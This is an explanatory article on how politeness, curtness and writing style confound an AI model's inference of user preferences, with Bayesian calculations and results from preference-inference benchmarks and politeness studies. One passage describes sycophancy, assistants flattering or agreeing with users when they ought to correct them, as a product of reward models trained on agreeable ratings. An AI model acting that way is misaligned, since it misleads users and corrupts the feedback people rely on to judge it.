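# Confounds in inferring user preferences from conversations with AI assistants

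## What an assistant tries to learn from a conversation

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, do it constantly because users seldom say how long or blunt an answer should be, or what it should leave out. The assistant has to guess from the user's messages, and the guess can be wrong when something other than the preference, even ordinary courtesy, shaped those messages.

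Suppose a student who works evenings asks an assistant for a revision plan and gets a timetable that fills every evening for a month. The student replies "Great, thanks!", closes the window and draws up their own plan. The assistant has to judge what it can conclude from that message.

A thank-you is weak evidence that the user liked the answer. People who like an answer often do thank the assistant, and researchers who label chat logs rely on this. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the prompts that software developers write to AI tools, counts "Great!" and "thanks!" as signs of a satisfied user in its labelling rules. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how people use ChatGPT, treats thanks as social upkeep that often comes at the end of a successful exchange. The student's thanks were also social upkeep, but the exchange had failed. The next section calculates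 how much weight the assistant should give a thank-you, which depends on how often dissatisfied users write one too.

### What counts as a preference

A preference is a user's ranking of possible answers or outcomes, such as short answers over long ones. A norm is a rule of conduct that a user or group follows and expects others to follow, such as sharing equally. A user can write the same sentence because of either one. For example, someone who asks for help with an inheritance and writes "split it three ways" may like equal shares best, or may want more but think it wrong to ask. An assistant that records "prefers equal splits" will be wrong about the second kind of user, and the mistake will show when that user wants help haggling over a used car, where no rule of equal shares applies.

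A message has content, which is what it asserts or asks for, and manner, which is how the user worded it. "Could this be a little shorter?" and "why is this so long" have nearly the same content. The difference in manner may mean that the second user is more annoyed, or that they are typing on a phone.

The word "preference" itself covers three things. A stated preference is what the user says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices, ratings or reactions favour. A held preference is what they would endorse when informed and free of social pressure. The student stated a wish for a revision plan, reacted as if the timetable would do, and held a preference for a plan that leaves the evenings free. (Drawing up another plan was revealing too, but the assistant never saw it.)

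Nobody can observe a held preference directly, so it has to be inferred. Economists have long used a similar distinction. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as the person's actual interests. They name five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Several of these apply at once to chat users, who take whatever answer comes first, often on a subject they asked about because they don't know it.

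Some psychologists would object that the held preference may not exist. Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering the question. His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where players saw two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players split about evenly when choosing between the bets, but 87% of those who chose the safer one set a higher minimum selling price for the other. On Slovic's account, a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money and a choice draws it to the odds, so there is no special reason to treat either response as the true preference.

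The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit preference reversal, but still found it. Later experimenters did remove it, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic claims only that people construct their preferences when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgery. A person with a seafood allergy, for example, already has a settled preference about prawns.

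Evidence from users of AI models is mixed on whether people hold stable preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described, two years earlier, how they wanted AI models to behave. Shown their old statements, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests stability, but it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 46.8% edited their statements when given the chance. The same people also rated four conversations on a scale from 0 to 100 and ranked them in the same sitting. The ratings and ranking put the same conversation first in only 68.8% of trials. Slips and near-ties probably explain some of the mismatches, but 31.2% is a large share for two questions about the same four conversations. Preferences that users already hold seem a reasonable thing for an assistant to try to learn on settled, familiar matters. When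 a user faces a hard choice for the first time, however, how the assistant asks may help create the preference it then records.

### Where the inference happens

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. A user has a hidden state *u*, a list of their current preferences on each dimension that matters. In a situation *x*, a reply *r* has the value *R(x, r; u)* for that user. The assistant never sees *u* and can learn about the user only from *H*, the history of conversations. It needs a score *s(r | H, x)* that ranks replies as *R* would. But *H* reflects the user's manners as well as their wishes, and the same *H* can fit several different values of *u*.

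Within a single conversation, the model bases its next answer on the messages so far. If it treats the student's thanks as approval of a crowded timetable, it may offer another one ten minutes later. The student can still object, and if the model has no memory between conversations, the error won't affect later ones.

Many assistants now also keep a user profile, a stored summary of inferred traits and preferences that the assistant receives at the start of later conversations. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed systems usually personalize this way, by inserting text about the user into the system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's first message). A mistaken inference can then stay in the profile after the evidence for it is gone. A profile that reads "likes detailed timetables" no longer contains the two polite words that led to it, so the model can't reconsider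 them in a later conversation. A profile also doesn't always help when the information in it is good. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants saw one answer from each of four assistants and picked their favourite. They chose the assistant with a description of them in its prompt 17.7% of the time, and the generic model 22.0%. Kirk and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the personalized assistant's shorter answers, so the choices may not show what participants thought of the personalization itself.

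Developers also infer user preferences when they train an assistant. They collect preference data, records of which of several answers people chose or rated higher. They use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores well. Some methods instead train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference data can also come from ordinary users rather than paid raters. *WildFeedback* (2024) drew training data from 148,715 logged multi-turn conversations, counting gratitude and praise among the signs of satisfaction, and found feedback signals in about 12.8% of them. Misreading these signals during training affects all users, including those who never thank an assistant.

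Training is also one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them or be more reserved. If raters reward agreeable answers, a reward model learns to give such answers higher scores. The resulting flattery can then change how users reply, which changes the evidence for the next round of inference about their preferences.

### Noise and confounds

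Confounds are a more serious problem than noise when inferring what a user prefers. Noise shifts the evidence in random directions, so it averages out with more data. A confound is a factor other than the preference that systematically shapes the evidence, so more data of the same kind does not remove the error.

Suppose the student, thinking it over calmly, would give short plans 6 out of 10 and long plans 5. Mood shifts each actual rating by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. After four ratings of each kind, the short plans have the higher average about 76% of the time. After 400 of each, they practically always do, because the random shifts mostly average out.

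If the student politely gives long plans an extra 1.5 points because they look like more work, the expected rating of those plans rises to 6.5. After four ratings of each, the short plans still come out ahead by chance about 36% of the time. After 400, that happens about once in 5,000 times. Collecting more data therefore makes the assistant less likely to be right about which plans the student prefers. Pooling ratings from many users does not help either if most of them share this habit.

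The student's politeness distorted the ranking because it raised some ratings more than others. If the student had added 1.5 points to every plan, short or long, the ranking would have stayed the same, and only an assistant trying to judge whether a plan was good enough would have been misled. We can therefore predict little about how badly an assistant will misjudge users from their politeness unless we also know whether it varies with what the assistant is comparing.

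### How well models do without deliberate confounds

Even when the evidence is accurate, models infer preferences from past conversations rather badly. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025), a widely used test, contains 756 histories, each with eight past sessions and a new request. In every session, a language model plays a user whose preference depends on the circumstances. One such user, a researcher, wants to stress classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational ones when working with Dr. Park. The simulated user scores each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it fits the preference, hints at what is wrong with the answer, and continues until one scores 10. The model being tested then reads the history and predicts what the user will want in the new request.

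Kim and colleagues measured precision, the share of the model's guesses that match the true preference, and recall, the share of the true preference that the guesses cover. None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% and 64.6%, so about half of what it attributed to the user was wrong or irrelevant. When given only the relevant sessions, it reached 69.6% and 84.5%. The researchers read 50 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 86% applied a preference from the wrong circumstances, such as using Dr. Park's rule for Dr. Chen's paper. When given the true preference, nearly all the models wrote answers that satisfied it, so the difficulty was in inferring the preference.

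These simulated users were also unusually straightforward. A session in CUPID ended only once an answer fully met the user's preference, so no user wrote "Great, thanks!" and left dissatisfied. Its scores therefore reflect something close to a best case, in that politeness never hid dissatisfaction.

Some apparent failures to infer a preference are failures to use information the model already has. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), users stated a preference outright and asked a related question later. After ten turns of unrelated talk, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. A one-sentence reminder to consider earlier preferences raised GPT-4o's rate from 7% to 98% on questions about restaurants, but only to 23% after 300 turns. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested later models, including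 GPT-5, on preferences that ranged from plain statements to hints scattered over several sessions. Performance still fell as the hints became fainter and the history longer. The researchers also suspected that multiple-choice tests overstate the models' ability, because the right option often stands out even to a reader who knows nothing about the user.

HorizonBench is the most demanding update. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after an event such as a promotion. The user mentions the event but not what it changed, though later conversations may show it. Each question offers five replies. The researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history. This removes questions that give away the answer, but it also lowers scores, in some cases below the 20% expected from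 random guessing. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. On a subset of 200 questions about changed preferences, two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% respectively.

Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help these two models (27.0% and 58.0%), although it had helped every model in CUPID. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The two benchmarks differ too much to compare cleanly, but the newest models seem to have less trouble finding the evidence than drawing the conclusion from it. People could usually draw that conclusion. When three annotators read the conversation about the event and knew the old preference, a majority of them picked the intended new one on 86.7% of 60 questions.

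An assistant that cannot infer a preference can ask the user. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested this with seven AI agents that carry out tasks on a phone, using 130 tasks whose instructions left out details. Some of the missing details were in the user's activity history, and others had to come from the user. The agents had the most trouble recognizing when only the user could supply a detail.

Nearly all of this rests on simulated users, and *UserToolBench* (2026), another such benchmark, warns that synthetic dialogue may not match the way real people hesitate, correct a misunderstanding or express a preference. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users often express strong negative emotions, while simulated users stay neutral or cheerful. Simulated users also resemble one another far more than real users do. Variation within one user's behaviour was about 0.29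 times the variation between users for real people, and 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users. Benchmarks of this kind therefore leave out much of the negative emotion and most of the individual differences that an assistant has to account for when inferring preferences.

PRISM-X compares a model's predictions with real people's preferences, though the model, GPT-4o, is an older one. Kirk and colleagues gave it each participant's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations as the participant would. It identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while people agreed with themselves 68.8% of the time. It predicted average preferences much better than individual ones. Across all participants, its estimates of how the four assistants compared had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones.

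## A Bayesian model of how tone misleads the inference

Bayes' rule sets how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the student was satisfied with the revision plan. It starts from prior odds, which express how much likelier satisfaction seemed than dissatisfaction before the reply came. The reply multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a satisfied user would write it divided by the probability that a dissatisfied user would:

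*new odds = old odds × P(reply | satisfied) / P(reply | dissatisfied)*

Here *P(reply | satisfied)* stands for the probability of the reply if the user is satisfied.

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant assumes satisfied users write thanks 60% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%. Each thank-you then multiplies the odds that the user is satisfied by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If satisfaction and dissatisfaction seemed equally likely at first, three thank-yous in a row bring the odds to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

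Thanks are weaker evidence of a preference than of satisfaction, because students with different preferences can be satisfied by the same plan. Suppose the plan would satisfy 90% of students who like full timetables and 20% of those who want their evenings free. A student who likes full timetables then writes thanks with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a student who wants free evenings does so with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. One thank-you is therefore 6 to 1 evidence that the student is satisfied, but only 2.75 to 1 evidence that the student likes full timetables.

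Some recent systems track preferences by this kind of updating. The flight-recommendation assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) assigns a probability to each set of tastes the user might have, revises the probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several written guesses about the user, such as a liking for concise details, and weights each by how well it predicts which answer the user selects. It skips greetings, typos and other turns that carry no reliable evidence about preferences. Both systems learn from choices, so the user's courtesy affects them less. Greetings are still useful to an assistant that reads tone, because they show how the user writes when there is no answer to judge.

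### Adding the user's manner

Suppose the user is a habitual thanker, who writes thanks 90% of the time when satisfied and 80% when dissatisfied. One thank-you multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and three multiply them by 1.42. The assistant should be 59% confident that the user is satisfied, but it is 99.5% confident. It applied Bayes' rule correctly but used likelihoods that describe a different kind of user. This mistake doesn't require an unusual conversation, since a dissatisfied habitual thanker writes three thanks in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

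The assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it has, but it can treat the kind of user as a second hidden cause and average over the possibilities. If it gives ordinary users and habitual thankers equal prior weight, the probability of three thanks is the average of 0.6³ and 0.9³, or 0.4725, for a satisfied user, and the average of 0.1³ and 0.8³, or 0.2565, for a dissatisfied one. The odds of satisfaction are then 1.84 to 1, or about 65%. The same three messages are much better evidence of whether the user thanks habitually, raising the probability of a habitual thanker from 50% to 85%.

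The order of the calculation matters. The assistant multiplies likelihoods across messages for each kind of user, then averages over the kinds. Across this mixed population, satisfied users write thanks 75% of the time and dissatisfied users 45%, and those averages are the right likelihoods for a single message. An assistant that multiplied them over three messages with thanks would get (0.75/0.45)³, or 4.63 to 1, and be 82% confident that the user was satisfied. It would count the same habit three times by treating each thank-you as independent evidence.

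The assistant that ignores manner does even worse in a longer conversation. A dissatisfied habitual thanker writes thanks in eight out of ten messages on average. The table gives the probability of satisfaction that an assistant would calculate from such a conversation if it started from even odds.

| What the assistant assumes | Thanks in 3 of 3 messages | Thanks in 8 of 10 messages |
|---|---|---|
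| Every user thanks at the ordinary rates | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| This user is a habitual thanker | 59% | 39% |
| Either kind of user is equally likely | 65% | 51% |
| Average rates apply, and each message is independent | 82% | 92% |

The correct figure falls to 39% because of the two messages without thanks. When a user habitually thanks the assistant, a message without thanks doubles the odds of dissatisfaction (0.2/0.1), while a message with thanks hardly changes them.

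This calculation assumes that satisfaction stays constant, so that all the messages are evidence about the same thing. If the user liked the first answer and hated the third, the assistant would have to judge each reply separately. The calculation also assumes that thanks are independent once we fix the user's satisfaction and kind. That fails if someone who has just said thanks feels silly repeating it. The assistant must also know the four rates, which is a harder requirement to meet. It can try to estimate a user's own baseline, which a later section covers. However, some biases provably cannot be detected from behaviour, and the proof is covered separately.

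Language models can do some of this two-cause inference. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on evidence that arrived over several turns. In one task, the models had to infer a patient's hidden communication style and allow for it when interpreting the evidence. Larger models inferred the style more reliably. In a simpler task about biased coins, however, larger models sometimes became more certain than Bayes' rule allows. An assistant with that tendency could give too much weight to repeated thanks even if it had judged the user's manner correctly.

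### Why dissatisfied people say kind things

So far the thanking rates have been given. A model from cognitive science derives rates of this kind from what speakers are trying to achieve. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, propose that a speaker weighs being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both. In their main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann's true opinion *s* is a rating from 0 to 3 hearts. The value to her of making the remark *w* is:

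*U(w; s) = ω₁ · ln P(s | w) + ω₂ · E[V(s) | w] + ω₃ · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)*

The probabilities are Bob's after he hears the remark. The first term, being informative, is high when Bob would guess Ann's true opinion. The second, being kind, is the average value to Bob of the ratings he might infer, which Yoon and colleagues measure by the number of hearts. The third, appearances, reflects Ann's wish for Bob to think she has a certain mix of goals, *φ*, where 1 means purely informative and 0 purely kind. The weights *ω* show how much she cares about each term, and *C* is a small penalty for longer remarks. Ann chooses a remark with probability proportional to *exp(α · U)*, so she usually picks one of high value but not always the best, and a larger *α* makes her pick the best one more often.

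Bob has to work backwards from the remark to Ann's opinion and her goals together:

*P(s, φ | w) ∝ P(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)*

Bob considers every combination of opinion and goals Ann might have and weights each by how likely it was to produce her remark. To keep the reasoning from going round forever, he imagines a simpler Ann who weighs only informativeness and kindness and expects to be taken literally. If Ann says "amazing", she may think the poem is excellent or she may be sparing his feelings. Kindness doesn't easily explain "terrible", so Bob can take it more or less at face value.

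This repeats the calculation for the two kinds of user, with *φ* in place of the thanking habit. When *φ* is 0, Ann thinks only of how Bob will feel, and her opinion of the poem doesn't affect what she says. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her praise is no evidence about the poem. The habitual thanker's ratio, 1.125, is close to that. An assistant that assumes a high *φ* when the user's is low will overrate the answers that user praises.

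To test the model of the speaker, Yoon and colleagues had 202 people read 12 such scenarios, one for each combination of four ratings and three goals. Ann wanted to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. Participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When she disliked the work and wanted to be both accurate and kind, they chose negated remarks such as "It wasn't terrible" more often than when she had only one of those goals.

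The full model explained 97% of the variance in these choices, but a version without the kindness term explained 96%. Such high figures are easy to reach because participants almost never chose some remarks. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another and penalize needless flexibility. The full model beat the next best by a factor of at least 50,000.

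Even when Ann's only stated goal was accurate feedback, the fitted weight on appearances was 0.62, against 0.36 for informativeness and 0.02 for kindness. If users of AI assistants are similar, their feedback will still partly reflect how they want to come across, even when they are asked to be frank. But participants were choosing from eight phrases on behalf of an imaginary person, which differs from typing a reply to a chatbot.

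*How to handle the truth* derives indirect speech from two goals, being truthful enough and being kind, so a model of politeness may not need a separate goal of managing appearances. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* explains politeness as a combination of strategic choice and conformity to what a community usually says. Convention seems the more likely explanation for much of the thanks that people give to software. A user can type "thanks" without thinking about the assistant's feelings, and a model that explains politeness only by kind intentions may miss this habit.

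The assistant is in Bob's position, which the 2020 experiment did not test. *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) had tested it with an earlier version of the model that had no term for appearances. Its 35 participants learned what a speaker had said about, for example, a cake, and whether he wanted to be honest, nice or mean. They then guessed his real opinion on a scale of five hearts. They inferred a clearly lower rating from a nice speaker's praise than from an honest speaker's. When the remark was negative, such as "it was bad", niceness made no difference. The model explained 97% of the variance in average guesses for honest and nice speakers. It did worse for mean speakers, because participants heard a mean speaker's "amazing" as sarcasm, which the model does not include.

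Another 45 people judged the speaker's goals from the remark and the true rating, and the model explained 82% of the variance in their judgments. People can thus correct for kindness when they know the speaker intends it, and can recognize it when they know the true rating. An assistant typically has only the words, a harder case that neither experiment tested.

A language model may also have an inaccurate picture of how people phrase their opinions. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave Yoon's scenarios to several models that are now outdated. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, but a small Llama model's correlated at only 0.11. Even the better models tended to settle on one remark where people's choices varied, and they sometimes softened bad news when told to be informative. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025),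 in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the 2020 formula to models and found that instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights more than people's. These studies examined how models speak rather than how they interpret users, but a model that relied on its own speech patterns to interpret users would probably produce likelihood ratios that are too extreme.

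### Feedback as a choice among options

Politeness is a special case of a more general problem in learning from people. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that roughly maximizes a reward *r*, a score for how much the person wants each outcome. Two things define the choice. One is the set of options the person chose from, which is often unstated, and the other is a grounding function *ψ*, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability of choosing option *c* is:

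*P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))*

The sum runs over all the options *c′*, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best one. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward.

Switching a robot off is a simple example. The person can switch it off, so that it stays where it is, or do nothing, so that it carries on. If they switch it off, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stay put, and can avoid similar actions later. Language works the same way. "Do not go into the water" is compatible with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues show that their account of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, the framework that Yoon's model extends.

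Experiments show that people praise and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate praise into what the robot did and punishment into what the person had expected it to do. For a chat assistant, thanks would stand for the answer it gave, and a complaint for the answer the user had hoped for. In the formula, only the reward can make thanks more likely, so if courtesy makes them more likely, the assistant will attribute that effect to the answer.

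One fix is to add a constant to the exponent for thanks, regardless of the answer. In the running example, satisfaction raises an ordinary user's odds of writing thanks from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. Suppose courtesy raises a dissatisfied user's odds to 4:1 (80%), and satisfaction still multiplies them by 13.5. A satisfied user then writes thanks at odds of 54:1, or 98% of the time. Each thank-you is still weak evidence of satisfaction, at 0.98/0.8 or about 1.23:1, but a missing one is 11:1 evidence of dissatisfaction. A missing thank-you from a very polite user may therefore be quite informative, provided the assistant knows how polite they are.

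A user's manner can also mislead this kind of learner about which options the user had. If someone would never leave a conversation without saying thanks, silence was not an option for them, so their thanks are not evidence of approval. An assistant that thinks they could have stayed silent will treat the thanks as approval. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who effectively could not judge a cheaper package on its merits, so a robot wrongly learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about the person's options updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

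Combining signals adds a further risk. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of different signals, which is valid if the signals are independent given the reward. A habit that affects several signals breaks that condition, as it did for the assistant that reached 82%. This can happen within a single message if an assistant counts "great", "thanks" and an exclamation mark as separate signs of approval.

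How much harm a wrong model of the person does depends on how wrong it is. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew in what way a person was irrational with learners that always assumed the standard formula above. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of the person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses it. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In that case small mistakes cause limited errors, but the mistake about the habitual thanker was large, since the assistant assumed that 10% of dissatisfied replies would include thanks and the true figure was 80%.

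### Reading sentiment as reward

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built learners that infer what a person wants from the tone of free-form messages. They based the learners on a two-player game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but could not see the values. The other player could, and sent chat messages after each round. The researchers recorded 104 pairs playing ten rounds each.

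Their simplest learner, which they call "literal", splits each message into a sentiment score *ζ* and a list *f* of the features it refers to. "Not a good move" scores −10 and refers to whatever the robot has just collected, while "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and refers to yellow objects. The learner then looks for the feature values *w* that best explain the scores:

*ζ = f · w + noise*

This equation has no term for the teacher's usual tone. Suppose a cheerful teacher's messages all score 8 points higher than the content warrants. The learner scales the entries of *f* to add up to 1, so adding 8 to every score is the same as adding 8 to the value of every feature. A shape worth −5 then looks worth 3, and the robot picks it up. The robot still ranks the shapes correctly, but it also has to decide whether each one is worth collecting at all. The learner also assumes very little noise,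 with a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30, so it treats even a single cheerful message as a precise measurement.

A second, "pragmatic" learner explicitly assumes something about how teachers phrase their messages. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good, so this learner gives a message with neutral sentiment a score of 15. It also lowers the value of features that the teacher did not mention. Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 new people with the artificial learners. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the pragmatic one 42.8%, and a neural network trained on the earlier games 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score.

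Reading neutral messages as approval suited this game, where the teacher's job was to point the robot towards valuable objects. It would be riskier in a chat, where a neutral reply may come from a satisfied user who is always terse or from one who has given up on getting a better answer.

The neural network improved the most when its messages came from many teachers instead of one. Sumers and colleagues suggest that it may be vulnerable to individual teachers' communication styles. A personalized assistant faces the less favourable case, since all its messages come from one user.

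## Politeness, rudeness and writing style as misleading cues

The previous section used invented rates, with ordinary users thanking the assistant for 60% of the answers that satisfied them. Real users seem to be much less polite. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) used a language model to classify how users addressed Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in 249,834 conversations. The model labelled 81.5% of them blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential.

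The conversations are a random sample from free and paying users of the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code. The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote the instructions for the classifier, and Anthropic ran it and gave them the totals. Anthropic had first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5%, so rudeness may be more common than 0.9%.

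The check on the classifier was weak. For each attribute, Shao and colleagues hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and the model's labels agreed with theirs 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the model matched all of their labels, but agreement on the conversations used for tuning is poor evidence of accuracy on others. The sample was also so small that a classifier that is right 74% of the time would label ten new conversations perfectly about once in 20 attempts. And if rude conversations are as rare in WildChat as on Claude.ai, a random sample of ten would include no rude ones about 91% of the time.

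The blunt and neutral categories also overlap. A blunt user writes terse commands or bare requests, without softening them or acknowledging the answers. A neutral user is matter-of-fact and leaves out the usual politeness markers. "Summarize this article" fits both descriptions, so the split between 81.5% and 11.6% may mostly reflect how the model handled the overlap. It is safer to add the two together and conclude that about 93% of conversations contained little or no "please" and "thank you". This figure is approximate because each conversation got a single label and the model may have ignored one "thanks" in a long exchange.

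### How much curtness can reveal

These base rates limit what an assistant can learn from a curt message. By Bayes' rule:

*P(dissatisfied | blunt) = P(dissatisfied) × P(blunt | dissatisfied) / P(blunt)*

Bluntness can multiply the probability of dissatisfaction by at most 1.23 (1/0.815), because the overall probability of bluntness is 0.815 and the probability that a dissatisfied user is blunt can't exceed 1. If one user in five is dissatisfied, at most 24.5% of blunt users are, and only if every dissatisfied user is blunt. Even if the classifier overcounts and only half of all conversations are blunt, bluntness can at most double the probability of dissatisfaction.

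Rudeness could be much stronger evidence because it is so rare, but an assistant that relied on it would miss nearly all the trouble. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Even if every rude conversation contained friction, only 1.8% of the conversations with friction were rude. (Friction is a broader category than dissatisfaction. It includes vague requests that the user then clarified, and it often led to a better answer.)

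A missing thank-you is also very weak evidence of dissatisfaction when most people never write one. Suppose 8% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied ones thank the assistant. A thank-you then multiplies the odds of satisfaction by 4, but its absence multiplies the odds of dissatisfaction by only 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. For the habitual thanker in the previous section, a missing thank-you doubled the odds of dissatisfaction.

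These limits apply when the assistant knows nothing about the user. If someone who normally writes full, polite sentences suddenly types "no. shorter", they may well be annoyed.

Users can be curt for reasons unrelated to the answers they get, and familiarity with the software seems to be one of them. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Politeness markers became less common, but the largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was a drop in how often users named the action they wanted. They might paste in a text and leave ChatGPT to work out what to do with it. Šekrst and Karlić attribute this to users learning how much the system can infer from a short message. If they are right, an assistant that treated curtness as displeasure would misread users who were curt because they expected it to understand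 them.

Messages that served only a social purpose, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 2.3% (23 messages) to 1.6% (16 messages), a drop that could easily be due to chance. All the messages also came from conversations that users chose to share publicly, and people may share their more presentable ones.

Some users are curt on purpose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who adopted a colder, more technical tone to discourage the assistant from flattering them. An assistant might take this tone as a sign of unhappiness and respond with extra warmth, which the user was trying to avoid.

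Research datasets can give a very different impression of how people write. Hu, Lee and Chen (2022), in *Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?*, applied an automatic politeness classifier to MultiWOZ, a standard collection of dialogues about booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The classifier rated 99% of the users' messages as polite. This percentage isn't directly comparable with those in the Claude study, which used a different classifier and unit of analysis. Still, a system that learned from MultiWOZ how often people say thank you would badly misjudge the users of Claude.ai.

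An assistant might also fail to understand rude requests. Hu and colleagues had eight native English speakers rewrite 10,667 messages rudely while keeping their content, and six leading systems of the time had difficulty with the rewritten requests. Current language models seem to cope better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions slightly more accurately when the prompts were rude, but Šekrst and Karlić cite a 2024 study in which impolite prompts could lower performance. Even a model that understands a rude request can draw the wrong conclusion about the person who wrote it.

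### Generous users who insult people

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tested whether tone interferes with learning what people want. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

Every player was a copy of GPT-4. The simulated users followed a fixed policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". Altruistic users offered nearly the whole pot and selfish ones almost nothing. The assistant started with a random policy and had to infer the users' policy from the games. Each round consisted of eight games between users and two between a user and the assistant, with the assistant proposing in one and responding in the other. A separate copy of GPT-4 then read the record of the round and wrote a short new principle for the assistant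 to follow. The copy playing the assistant was given this principle but not the record. Fränken and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated each condition 20 times.

When the users made their offers in plain language, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single rewrite. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs produced a selfish principle and the rest an altruistic one. The assistant settled on one policy in each run, so it never described the group as divided.

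The researchers then made tone conflict with behaviour. One altruistic user offered the other player all 16 dollars but added, "You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!" An obsequious but selfish user kept 31 of 32 dollars and said they hoped the other player would find this to be in their best interest. With both kinds of user, the assistant's offers still moved towards the user's, but more slowly, and had not fully matched them after five rounds.

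The result is striking because the assistant did not need to consider tone. The offers stated the amounts in figures, and a selfish user never gives away the whole pot, so one such offer should have been enough to show that the user was not selfish, whatever insults came with it. In the previous section's terms, the offer's likelihood ratio was so large that the tone's should have made no difference.

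The instructions may explain part of the delay, though. They required a general principle about how the users treat others and themselves, with no mention of offers, amounts or the game. Someone who gives away all their money while calling the recipient a swine does not treat people well in every respect, so a less than fully altruistic principle is a defensible summary of that person, even if it leads to smaller offers.

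Five rounds are also too few to tell whether the rude tone only slowed learning or was a true confound, whose effect would have remained after any number of rounds.

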